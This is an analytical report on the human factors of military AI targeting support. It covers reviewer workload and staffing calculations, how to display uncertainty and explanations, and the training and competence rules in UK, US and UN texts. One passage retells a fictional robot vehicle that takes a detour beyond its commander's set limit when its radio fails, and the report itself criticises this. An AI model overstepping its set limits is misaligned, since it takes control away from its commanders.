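Adding reviewers to a forward headquarters makes it a bigger target. Moving them to the rear protects them, but they then need a data link to see the footage. Pfaff (2026) warns in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph on AI in command systems, that collecting and moving data can produce signals that enemy sensors easily detect.

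The department's goals for human-system integration are the best total performance and the lowest cost of ownership. The second gives programme managers a standing reason to cut staff, since people are expensive. Pfaff cites a finding that AI enabled the fire-support staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. That may be a real saving, but anyone planning a similar cut also needs to know how many minutes each person had for each judgement, which cannot be determined from a headcount.

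### The process, step by step

If an Army division wanted software to search drone footage and nominate possible targets, human-factors specialists would start with mission and task analysis. They would sit with the analysts who do the work now and write down each decision, what information it requires, how long it takes and how it goes wrong. For one nomination, the list might include confirming the object in the original footage, checking when the drone filmed it, looking for civilians, comparing the location with the list of protected sites and finding a second source. The specialists need to observe the work in both good and bad conditions, because a procedure may take twice as long when the video is unclear and the radio is busy.

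Next they divide the work between people and software. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find (such as whether the truck is a launcher), and mysteries, which may never have an answer that anyone can confirm (such as why the enemy parked it there). Software is good at many puzzles. It can also suggest explanations for mysteries, but Pfaff leaves the judgement about them to commanders. The division of work also has to cover changes of control. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by officials, engineers and researchers, recommends defining each person's role at every level of autonomy and during the transitions between levels.

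The team then estimates workload and staffing by multiplying the expected number of nominations by the time each one takes. Many programmes could find their most serious problem with this simple calculation.

Interface design comes after these steps because the designers need the task list. If the analysis shows that reviewers always check the time of the footage, the display should show that time next to the nomination. A training needs analysis then compares the skills the job requires with those new arrivals already have, and the course must teach the difference. Some differences will be too large for any course, and the team then has to go back and change the display, the staffing or the division of work.

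Trials should use ordinary analysts from the units that will receive the system, not the developers or the best crew in the division. A typical trial might test them at the end of a night shift with a mix of correct and incorrect nominations. The European Defence Agency suggests modelling conditions in which the person is the main safeguard, including fatigue, boredom, lost connections and failed equipment. The trial team would record how long each check takes. It would also record how often reviewers accept correct nominations and reject incorrect ones, because the fastest reviewer may be accepting everything.

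The last step, review after fielding, compares the plan with what happens in use. The software may produce twice as many nominations as expected, or analysts may have invented a shortcut. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, published in 2025, recommends that units record both system flaws and user mistakes, much as they already report safety mishaps, and appoint a responsible AI officer to keep the records. Unless the records reach the people who control the design, the unit can respond only with more training.

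### An illustrative case: 600 nominations and three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers work a 12-hour shift, giving them 3 × 720 = 2,160 minutes in total. If the software makes 600 nominations in that time, they have 2,160 ÷ 600 = 3.6 minutes for each. The task analysis found that a sound check takes 10 minutes, so the team can check only 216 nominations, leaving 384 unchecked. Checking all 600 would take 6,000 minutes, or 8.3 reviewer shifts, so the unit needs nine reviewers.

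Nine reviewers is a minimum, because it assumes that they spend the whole shift on checks. If they can spend only 80 per cent of it on checks, the unit needs eleven. The average also hides surges. If 150 nominations arrive in one hour during an attack, three reviewers have 1.2 minutes for each, and even nine have only 3.6.

Better training would help but could not close this gap. To clear 600 nominations, the three reviewers would have to shorten a 10-minute check by almost two-thirds. If an excellent course cut it to eight minutes, they would clear 270. Part of the 10 minutes does not depend on skill, because reviewers have to wait for footage to load or for another section to say whether friendly troops are nearby. Training could even make checks longer, since an analyst who has learned how the model fails has more to look for.

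Well-trained reviewers in this position can check 216 of the 600 nominations properly and let the rest wait, or they can spend 3.6 minutes on each one. The second choice looks better in the records because every nomination has a reviewer's name against it. A commander reading them could easily conclude that people had properly checked all 600.

The buyer has options that the reviewers lack. If a better display put the footage, its time and the list of protected sites on one screen and saved four minutes per check, three reviewers could clear 360 nominations a shift, and clearing all 600 would take five reviewers instead of nine. The supplier could also raise the score required for a nomination until the software makes only 216 a shift, which three reviewers can check in full. The software would then probably miss more real targets, so a commander, not a software engineer, should make that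 choice. The unit could also require a full check of every nomination before it goes forward and accept that many will expire. This is safer than giving each nomination 3.6 minutes, but the force will have paid for 384 nominations a shift that it cannot use.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, an analysis of military AI risk by the think tank IAPS, argues that these systems increase the pace and scale of decisions and produce recommendations that people find hard to verify under time pressure. The example suggests that some of that pressure comes from procurement, because the buyer and the supplier largely determine how many other nominations are in the queue ahead of the launcher, even if the enemy may determine how soon it drives away.

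### What AI adds

All of this would apply to software without AI, but learned models make some of the work harder, starting with how to display uncertainty. Pfaff recommends interfaces that make uncertainty visible without overwhelming the user. A confidence score of 90 per cent is useful only if nominations with that score are right about nine times in ten where the unit is operating. Buyers need to test this, because a model can produce precise-looking scores that do not match its accuracy.

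Overall test scores can mislead in a similar way. Pfaff suggests that staffs use the F1 score to assess how well a system picks out unusual patterns. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model in the earlier launcher example has an F1 score of about 0.97 at the depot, where half the vehicles are launchers, but about 0.16 on the roads, where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher. A contract that requires an F1 score of 0.9 therefore means little unless it also specifies the proportion of launchers among the vehicles. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although striking a farmer's truck and missing a launcher are very different mistakes.

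Reviewers also need to know where information came from and how old it is. A map that refreshed a minute ago may show a vehicle that a satellite photographed yesterday. Pfaff's test of a display's accuracy includes whether it shows current information relevant to the decision. The European Defence Agency asks for data lineage, a record of where data originated and what has happened to it since. From that record, a reviewer probably needs only the sensor, the time, and whether two reports share a source. The full history can stay one click away for the maintainer.

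Explanations are hard to get right. The European Defence Agency wants systems to explain themselves so that operators can match their trust to what the system can do, but it warns against overloading them with information. CSET warns that large language models can state wrong information confidently, make up justifications and increase users' acceptance of bad recommendations. Both may be right, because some explanations are easier to check than others. If a system labels a vehicle a launcher "because of the long tubes visible in this frame", the reviewer can look at the frame and may find that the tubes are drainpipes. A fluent paragraph about the vehicle's likely role in an enemy attack gives the reviewer no such evidence to check, though it may be more convincing.

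Pfaff reports that most planning systems could not calculate with distances or terrain, so a model's answer about movement rates would be a guess. Newer models can pass such questions to a route calculator, but a column's arrival time looks the same on the screen either way, so the display should show which method produced it. A trial can test whether a style of explanation helps by giving explanations to one group of reviewers and none to another, and including plenty of wrong recommendations. If the first group accepts more of the wrong ones, the explanations are doing harm, even if the reviewers say they like them.

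Buyers also have to plan for conditions that nobody tested. CSET raises this problem, and the human factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) illustrates it with a fictional story about a drone operator. Enemy armoured personnel carriers are approaching, and jamming may cut her link at any moment. She can steer the drone in by hand or switch to an autonomous mode in which it finishes the attack alone. The drone's AI cannot tell friend from foe, and dust from the vehicles may confuse it. A colleague has just lost his connection while attacking by hand, so she chooses the autonomous mode. Her video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, farther away than she has experienced before, and she can no longer abort. A teammate watching through another drone tells her that the vehicle has stopped.

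The attack succeeds, but she learns little about why. Her interface gave her no estimate of the drone's chances in dust, and one success may persuade her that dust does not matter. The annex lists questions that her training should have answered, such as whether a drone that loses its target looks for the same one again or picks another. No instructor can answer that unless the developer has tested it and passed on the result. The story is about a weapon. A targeting analyst usually has more time and can ask for another look, but needs the same kind of warning when the weather, terrain or camouflage differs from anything the software was tested on.

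The European Defence Agency's recommendations come from months of expert discussion, not from experiments, and the working group acknowledged that it had not followed a formal process for defining requirements. The recommendations are a good checklist of what to test, but they are not evidence that any particular display makes operators safer.

### Judging whether the whole arrangement fits

Pfaff watched the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI targeting systems over four years and concluded that a record of accurate output is not enough to justify trust. Such a record works reasonably well for judging a model that identifies tanks, because a person can check the picture, but badly for judging one that proposes plans. Nobody can know beforehand whether a plan will succeed, and even the result may not show whether it was a good plan, since a plan that failed may have been the best one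 available. Pfaff proposes judging how well the combination of people, software and data fits the operation, and he divides fit into three parts.

To assess representational fit, a buyer would ask whether the system's picture of the battlefield is accurate, current and detailed enough without overwhelming the user, whether it shows its uncertainty, and how often the model receives data unlike anything in its training set.

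Inferential fit concerns the explanations that people and software draw from that picture. Pfaff describes a group of armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The staff wonder whether the formation is a feint or protects something valuable, such as an air-defence unit, and they look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either idea. To judge the system's help, they could score each hypothesis on how much of the evidence it explains, ignores or contradicts, and on whether it agrees with what they already know about the enemy.

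Staffs would assess adaptive fit by scoring the system again after each decision. The trend in scores would show whether the system takes in new information and helps staffs reconsider their goals as well as their methods.

Pfaff's measures describe a headquarters' work better than an accuracy figure does, but a buyer cannot yet put them in a contract, because he sets no pass marks and several of them depend on the opinions of the staff who use the system. One measure he recommends, "cognitive resonance", could do harm. The term comes from Putnoki and Orosz and refers to how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that always proposed what the commander expected would score close to 1, but it would be least useful when the commander was wrong. Pfaff himself warns that judging output by how well it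 matches experience can reinforce people's biases. A buyer who uses this measure should also run trials that count how often the software leads a staff to correct a mistaken view.

People tend to check a reliable system less, as Pfaff also discusses. After six months of good results, a manager will be tempted to move some reviewers to other work, just when those who remain have become less likely to notice an error.

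### Software that changes every week

Programme managers can reasonably object that all this takes too long. A task analysis, a training review and a proper trial may take months, and a supplier that updates its software weekly will have released a dozen or more versions by then, so the trial will have tested an outdated system. Delay also keeps operators on a version with known faults. The pressure to deliver comes from senior leadership. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 lets programme leaders quickly change a system's features to keep it on time and under budget.

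The rules do not require programmes to repeat the full process for every release, though the objection is a good argument against doing so. SAE International's standard for contractors, *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), includes guidance on tailoring its requirements to the Pentagon's various procurement routes, including one for software. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023) calls for frequent checks with end users and for managing human-system risks throughout a programme's life. In early 2025 the department issued guidebooks on testing AI-enabled systems and continuously updated software.

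The job also changes more slowly than the code. Reviewers will still need to check the footage, its time and the list of protected sites next month, so most of the task analysis stays valid. For each release, the team can check only whether it changes how many nominations arrive, what a symbol means, what the operator has to do, or where the model works well. A fix for slow-loading maps changes none of these and can go out the same day. A release that raises nominations from 600 to 800 a shift cuts the three reviewers' time to 2.7 minutes per nomination and raises the number of reviewers needed for sound checks from nine to twelve. The unit then has to make a staffing decision, even though the supplier may describe the release as a minor improvement in sensitivity.

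A retrained model is the hardest case, because the screen may look the same. Reviewers cannot learn what has changed from the release notes, since the developers may not know either. The team can run every new version on a fixed set of cases and compare the individual errors as well as the average. A model that improves from 90 to 93 per cent overall may have begun to fail on night footage, where reviewers had learned to trust it. If the pattern of errors has shifted, a few reviewers can spend an afternoon with the new version before anyone uses it in operations, and the others need at least a briefing on what is different. The European Defence Agency's annex likewise states that drone operators have to adjust their expectations through training as the AI changes.

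Software that is developed weekly also does not have to be delivered weekly. A unit could install security fixes immediately and accept a new model only between operations. To do this, it needs a contract that lets it hold a version back and requires the supplier to provide error rates for each release. Buyers will find these terms easier to get before they sign than afterwards.

Updates that each look minor can, over a year, leave operators with a job that nobody has analysed. CSET recommends certifying units regularly and sharing performance data with the system's testers. This should reveal some of the accumulated changes if the certifiers time the checks and count the nominations again.

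## Rules on who is competent to operate military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), published as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), is Britain's main rulebook on military AI. It creates many duties related to competence but does not specify what a unit's people should be able to do, which an inspector needs to know to certify the unit to use an AI system. JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice, and several of the points that matter most to operators are only recommendations.

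JSP 936 explicitly covers command software. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, learning algorithms in command-and-control applications, and decision-support tools that develop courses of action or allocate tasks. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. It applies to all ministry staff, including operators, maintainers and trainers.

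### What JSP 936 requires

Organisations, more than individuals, have a duty to ensure that people are competent. The Defence AI Centre, a central technical body, coordinates training requirements for AI-specific roles. Each major part of the ministry, such as the Army, has a nominated person who must ensure that everyone working with AI is suitably qualified and experienced for their role and the kind of AI involved. Leaders at every level are responsible for keeping their staff competent. An organisation must train and supervise people until they are competent enough, and must bring in outside help if it lacks the expertise.

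The UK Ministry of Defence wants training to teach users how a system behaves and where its limits are, so that they can adjust their trust to the conditions. It considers it essential for training to include edge cases, which are inputs near the limits of what the system can handle, and situations that force the team to return to older ways of working. Analysts who review possible rocket launchers, for example, could do an exercise in which fog ruins the model's accuracy halfway through a shift and they have to finish from raw footage. Such exercises would help counter the loss of unused skills that worried Bainbridge.

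JSP 936 does not specify how well anyone has to perform. It acknowledges that the ministry had "no set competency profiles" for AI-specific roles, and recommends that organisations analyse what each role requires. Suppose two intelligence squadrons use the same software. One gives its analysts an hour of slides. The other has them sort 100 nominations, 20 of them wrong, and holds back anyone who accepts more than two of the 20. Both could report in good faith that they had provided appropriate training.

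The ministry had some reason to leave this open, because the same rules apply to a language model in a personnel office and to software that plans an attack, and no single pass mark would suit both. But it could have set different standards for different roles, and it had not done so as of November 2024.

The rules on system limits are firmer. Developers must define the conditions in which a system works acceptably (its operational design domain) and tell operators what they are. Every model built for real-world use must come with enough information for people to judge its risks, and JSP 936 recommends that this include its known errors and weaknesses. Once the system is in use, the organisation must monitor its environment and performance. The ministry accepts that individual outputs may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It recommends that a subject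 expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions.

JSP 936 requires user-centred design throughout a system's life, including when the software changes. Designers must analyse which functions people should perform and which the AI should perform, partly to ensure that a person remains accountable for every effect. For military equipment, this process relies on the ministry's older human-factors rules, which do not specifically address AI.

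JSP 936 also states that the operator is not solely responsible for how a system behaves. The chain of officials who govern the system must name who is responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the accuracy of the training data. For every agreed use, someone must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable, and must review this if the use changes. Under such a rule, an inquiry into an event like the Tornado shootdown would start with a list of those responsible, including whoever approved the classification criteria.

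Each organisation shows that it complies through a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure suitable oversight of all its AI projects. Its board must send an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Projects with severe or critical ethical risks need that official's approval, or occasionally a minister's. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, the organisation must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. There is no equivalent rule for withdrawing an operator. The cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and lets organisations that cannot yet comply plan how they will. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026.

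### General safety rules and progress by 2025

British forces also have general rules on competence, which the UK Ministry of Defence updated on 1 September 2026. *JSP 815 Element 6* (2026) does not mention AI, but it states more directly who must do what. Anyone who controls or requires an activity must specify the level of safety competence it calls for. Commanders and managers must make sure that everyone working in their area, including contractors, is competent to do the work safely. Individuals should operate only equipment they are authorised and trained to use. When an organisation decides what competence a role needs, it should consider whether changes in the work require an update.

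A commander could use that last recommendation to justify retraining analysts after a major software release. But the ministry clearly had physical hazards in mind, since JSP 815 also includes an instruction not to wear loose clothing while operating equipment. It is unclear how far "safety" extends to the risk of nominating the wrong truck as a target. The ministry defines a safety-critical role as one that governs, oversees or advises on safety, which would probably exclude the analyst.

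JSP 815 rates organisations on a four-level scale from "unsatisfactory" to "substantial". An organisation earns the top rating for competence if it has robust processes for assessing its workforce and well-established arrangements for professional development. The scale therefore measures the assessment process, so an organisation could score well while using an easy test.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the first annual statements, describes what organisations had done in the year after JSP 936 appeared. Seventeen had nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some had begun to place responsible AI officers at working level, as CSET had recommended. The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". All the statements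 identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the biggest challenge.

That shortage affects the checks as well as the work, because senior officers do not certify systems themselves and rely on advice from technical experts, some of whom help in addition to their main jobs. The summary does not give the number of operators who were assessed or the number who failed. Training in AI ethics also differs from training on a particular system, since an analyst can understand the ministry's five ethical principles and still not know that the launcher model confuses drainpipes with rocket tubes. The summary is good evidence that the ministry built an oversight structure quickly, but little evidence about competence.

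### American rules on weapons and on training

The nearest American equivalent is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires the military services to certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The services must also review that training and doctrine periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Certification is a stronger duty than anything in JSP 936 because someone must make a formal finding about the operators, but the directive leaves the content of the test to the services.

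The directive applies only to weapon systems. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may find and prioritise targets but leave a person to choose which to engage. It therefore covers Patriot. Software that nominates targets to a headquarters does some of the same work but is not a weapon, so it is probably outside the directive unless it counts as part of one, for example because it feeds a rocket battery's fire controls directly. The service may therefore have to certify the battery's crew but not the analyst who sent it the target.

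Hepworth and colleagues cite the 2023 version of the directive as current, so it was apparently still in force when they wrote, though it could have been revised later in 2026. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of amending the directive.

Congress has asked for less on training. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020 required the Department of Defense to write a strategy for educating service members about AI, and the act for fiscal year 2026 required it to cover AI in its annual cybersecurity training. Neither provision requires anyone to qualify on a particular system, and an analyst could complete the cybersecurity course without seeing an AI system nominate a wrong target.

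### International commitments and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations, make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration comes closer to the needs of a targeting staff than Directive 3000.09 does, because it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons and includes the people who approve their use. But it is not legally binding, sets no minimum standard and has no inspectors.

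A UN group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been negotiating text on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, calls on states to take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but does not suggest how. It also calls for understandable interfaces and for training operators and those in the responsible chain of command. Under the draft, states should review whether a weapon still complies with the law of armed conflict if a modification significantly affects how it selects or engages targets.

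The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. It would not cover software that nominates targets for a person to approve, although automation bias is easiest to picture there, such as when a tired reviewer accepts another nomination. For an autonomous weapon, the bias would mostly affect the earlier decision to launch it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced through late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The chair's summary mentioned risk-reduction measures but not automation bias, so the final report may not include the December wording.

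The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, after opposition from the United States and Russia, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, so the talks have not yet produced any binding duty to train people.

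Governments have noticed the gap between principles and practice. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that participants in five regional consultations in 2025 wanted practical tools and guidance for putting the principles into effect. A tested standard for operators would be an obvious first tool.

| Text | Who is covered | Individual duty | Organisational duty | Measurable standard | Requalification after a system change | Enforcement |
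|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | UK ministry staff who develop or use AI, including decision support | Apply the rules; no personal test | Train and supervise staff until competent | None for people | None set; the organisation must retest the software | Annual statements, approval by level of risk, withdrawal of unsafe systems |
| JSP 815 Element 6 | All UK defence personnel, for safety | Operate only equipment they are authorised and trained to use (recommended) | Specify the competence needed and make sure workers have it | Four ratings, for organisations only | Consider updating competence when work changes (recommended) | Assurance ratings |
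| Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders of autonomous and semi-autonomous US weapons | Use the weapon with care and within the law | Certify operators' training and review it periodically | None; the services set the test | None set; changed systems need new testing | Senior approval for some weapons |
| US authorisation acts, fiscal years 2020 and 2026 | US defence personnel | Complete the annual cybersecurity training | Write an education strategy; cover AI in the training | None | None | Oversight by Congress |
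| Political Declaration | People who use or approve military AI in endorsing states | None | Train them on limitations and automation bias | None | None; states should monitor self-learning systems | None |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Operators and commanders of lethal autonomous weapons | Remain accountable for decisions | Train them and reduce automation bias | None | None; states should review significant modifications | None yet |

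When a system changes, these texts are much more likely to require a check of the software than of the people who use it. Retesting can show that an updated model still finds launchers, but not that the analysts know it has become worse at night. The British rules come closest to dealing with this. JSP 936 requires developers to involve users in testing a retrained system, and JSP 815 recommends considering whether competence needs updating, but neither requires analysts to requalify.

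### Responsibility of the operator or of the command

The rules also reflect a dispute about whose competence matters most. One side wants "meaningful human control", which Hepworth and colleagues describe as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene. They find that definitions of the term share four elements: an operator with enough training and experience to make informed decisions, the means and time for that operator to intervene, a predictable and reliable system, and an accountability framework that covers the system's whole life. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules to preserve such control over the use of force.

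The best argument for this view is that the operator may be the last person who can see that something has changed, such as a family walking up to the truck after the commander has approved the strike. The law of armed conflict requires those carrying out an attack to call it off if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. That duty has little effect unless someone who understands the situation is watching and has time to stop the strike. Naming an individual also helps prevent each office from assuming that another has checked. A rule that guarantees operators enough time can protect them too. If a sound check takes ten minutes and a reviewer gets only 3.6, the organisation has broken the rule, whatever the reviewer decides.

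Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command", a term Devitt introduced in 2023. They base their version on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to do it. A machine would work the same way, within limits people had tested and certified beforehand. Accountability would rest on the unit's whole system of training, procedures and command, rather than on one person's ability to stop the machine.

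There are also good reasons for this. Constant supervision depends on a data link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person loses the speed the force bought the machine for. Commanders already answer for subordinates they cannot watch. The Patriot record also supports looking beyond the operator, since several causes of the Tornado shootdown lay with people outside the van. An inquiry that stopped at the crew would have left those causes in place.

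Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, but the machine also exceeded its limit because the radio failed, which would be far more worrying if the limit concerned whom it could attack.

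The evidence for the concept is thin. Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" on whether machines could follow four of the principles of mission command, including the commander's intent and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues changed all four answers to "yes", partly on the basis of the story they wrote. They still answer "no" on mutual trust. They also expect commanders to need realistic training with the machines, so their approach would shift some of the training burden to commanders.

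Both sides want trained people, tested systems and clear accountability. They differ mainly on whether a force may let a machine act when nobody can stop it. That question arises less often with decision-support software, because a person approves the software's proposals. If the link to a headquarters fails, usually nobody approves the strike. Hepworth and colleagues extend their idea to all military AI, but a tool that suggests courses of action is more like a staff officer advising the commander than a platoon carrying out orders.

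For this kind of software, the organisation should probably carry the larger share of responsibility, because it decides how many nominations arrive, how long each reviewer has and what the training covers. It still has to test each operator, since a unit with excellent paperwork can have analysts who cannot recognise a wrong flag. In the earlier example of 600 nominations and three reviewers, the commander would answer for sending all 600 forward, and the reviewers would answer for the 216 they had time to check properly.

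## Courses and career fields for users, maintainers and commanders

In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University added lessons on AI to a US Navy robotics training course. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier et al., 2025) reports that trainees improved on quizzes about the lessons but not on a general test of AI knowledge. The researchers concluded that the general test was a poor measure and proposed testing job tasks instead.

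### The Navy trial

The robotics course lasted six weeks and included six modules for AI users. These covered what AI can and cannot do, data quality, limitations and troubleshooting, hardware, computer vision, and ethics. In each module, trainees took a short quiz, made decisions with AI tools in a simulated environment, applied the lesson to a Navy problem and took the same quiz again. The researchers left out two other modules, on language models and on decision support under uncertainty, as less relevant to robots. A targeting analyst would probably need those two most, so the trial is better evidence on how to test people than on what to teach a command staff.

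Thirteen people, five from the Navy and eight from local community colleges, took the course in mid-2024, and another 13 took it in March 2025. Most had only a high-school education. Each group then competed against five people who had not taken the course. These were Marines in 2024 and early-career intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance specialists in 2025. Only the second competition included AI tasks. The comparison groups took the general test only once, and assignment to groups was not random, so the comparison cannot show how much people learned from the modules.

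The researchers tested the first group with 30 questions from a published test for university students. Some were out of date, such as one that assumed AI could not understand irony. Others had little to do with the job, such as one asking whether natural language processing is a subfield of AI. The researchers replaced 17 of the questions with 13 new ones for the second group, but scores did not rise significantly on either version (p = 0.165 and p = 0.28). The first result is especially weak because the paper says in one place that three people took the final test and in another that twelve did. The second group's scores on the module quizzes did rise significantly (p = 0.0002). However, that group did worse after the course on the general test's questions about data, perhaps because the modules gave them practice in handling data but did not stress the terminology.

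The job tasks were more practical. Competitors photographed a scene from the viewpoint of a ground robot looking for intruders, organised the pictures for training a model, and explained their choices. They also drove a robot for three minutes to photograph objects, labelled the images and used them to train a recognition model. Finally, they answered multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one, a model predicts landing-gear failures, but engineers' reports contain vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". The correct answer is that such inconsistent labels may make it hard to train the model.

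For the ten people with complete results, scores on the scenario questions correlated at 0.70 with their written explanations and 0.61 with the quality of the model they trained. Scores on the general test correlated less strongly with both, at 0.24 and 0.43, but more strongly with performance on the photography task, at 0.51 against 0.39 for the scenario questions.

With only ten people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 0.70 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the scenario questions may not predict performance better than the general test does. Competitors answered the scenario questions only after the course, so their scores cannot show whether the training helped. AI experts wrote the questions without help from naval experts, and Bogart and colleagues suspect that more realistic situations might have worked better.

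The reasoning behind job-based tests is more convincing than the numerical evidence for them. An analyst has to decide whether to believe a flag, and someone who can define machine learning may still accept one that labels hay bales as a rocket launcher. Asking analysts to sort flags whose correct answers are known tests that decision directly.

### What each role needs

In *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, an article in a National Defense University journal, Cruickshank (2023) argues that most military personnel will only use AI, far fewer will maintain it, and very few will design it. He says the number of people in each role should therefore fall steeply as the required technical skill rises. He compares this with military medicine, in which every soldier learns emergency procedures, units have medics, and only a few people become surgeons.

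Cruickshank's scheme has five layers: users, leaders and buyers, technicians, "functionaries", and experts. The table separates leaders from buyers and combines the last two layers. Cruickshank does not say how to test anyone, so the tests are suggestions.

| Role | Depth | What they need to know or do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Basic concepts, plus close knowledge of their own system | Recognise when the system is not working properly | Sort correct and incorrect nominations in the time the job allows |
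| Senior leaders | Overview, with no hands-on technical work | Recognise which problems suit AI and what its failures look like | Question a staff recommendation that contains an unsupported claim |
| Buyers | Overview; more for those who test systems | Judge suppliers' proposals and obtain systems that troops can use and maintain | Find the missing evidence in a sample bid |
| Maintainers | Hands-on skill with particular systems | Check data, monitor models and adjust them | Find and repair a planted fault |
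| Technical specialists | Usually a master's degree or more | Handle complex models and build tools for a unit's own problems | Build a tool that passes a test by an outside team |

Cruickshank notes that a map application and a camera's detection model malfunction for different reasons, so users need training on the specific system they use. He suggests adding this to new equipment training, which the Army gives when it issues equipment. That is a sensible start, but the Army would have to repeat some of the training whenever a new model fails in ways the previous one did not.

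A maintainer may be an expert at adjusting vision models while a specialist with a doctorate in another branch of AI has only basic knowledge of them, so the layers do not rank people by ability. For the same reason, a degree should not exempt anyone from qualifying on a particular system.

### Maintainers

AI models need maintenance even when nothing breaks, because they can become less accurate as conditions move away from those in their training data. Engineers call this model drift. For example, enemy crews may start draping launchers in new netting, or the first snow may change how vehicles look from above.

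Maintainers first have to keep the data current. They watch the live feeds and check that no source's format has changed. They also check that reference data, such as the list of hospitals and other protected sites, is up to date, because an old list looks the same on the screen as a new one.

Monitoring the model is harder, because its apparent accuracy depends on what is on the battlefield. Suppose the launcher model still catches 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other trucks. If an area contains 50 launchers and 950 other trucks, the model raises about 57 flags, and 83 per cent of them are right. If 40 of the launchers leave, it raises about 19 flags, and half of them are right. The model has not changed, but analysts will probably complain that it has become worse.

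A maintainer can investigate by running the model on a fixed set of images with known answers. If it scores as well as before, the mix of vehicles may have changed. But old images will not reveal a problem with new netting, so the maintainer also needs recent, reliably labelled images. Reviewing flags will not uncover missed launchers, so somebody also has to search a sample of the footage in which the model flagged nothing.

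When an update arrives, the maintainer should check it for new kinds of error before analysts rely on it, and keep the old version ready to restore. The maintainer also depends on analysts for fault reports that are more specific than "model wrong". A useful report includes the image, the time, the weather, the model version, what the object actually was and how the analyst knows.

Cruickshank expects defence contractors to build most military AI into larger systems, and uniformed personnel to do at least some of the maintenance. The contract largely determines how much military maintainers can do. If the supplier withholds the model, test images and error logs, a soldier can restart the server and report the fault but cannot find its cause, however well trained. The supplier's engineers probably know the model best, but they may be unreachable when an enemy is jamming the headquarters' links.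 Military maintainers should at least be able to detect a fault, isolate the failing part and move the staff to a backup method without help.

The closest thing the US Army has to a maintainer qualification is a course for AI technicians, run with Carnegie Mellon. *AI Technicians* (Savelka, Kultur and colleagues, 2025) reports that the course trained 59 people in its first four years. It began as 16 weeks on cloud computing and grew to 32 weeks as the Army's idea of the job expanded. Trainees study full-time and in person, learning to run cloud services, program in Python, build data pipelines, and deploy and evaluate AI components. They then spend 16 weeks on a project for the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, where they will work.

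The course assesses trainees through graded projects, knowledge tests before and after each term, and presentations to university and Army staff. The pass mark in the first year was 70 out of 100. Scores later rose and became more consistent, but the course content had changed and the Army had begun to choose more technically able trainees, so teaching may account for only part of the improvement. Savelka and colleagues leave long-term studies of graduates' job performance to future research. The course prepares people to work at a software centre in Pittsburgh. A maintainer in a field headquarters would also need practice with weak communications links and damaged equipment.

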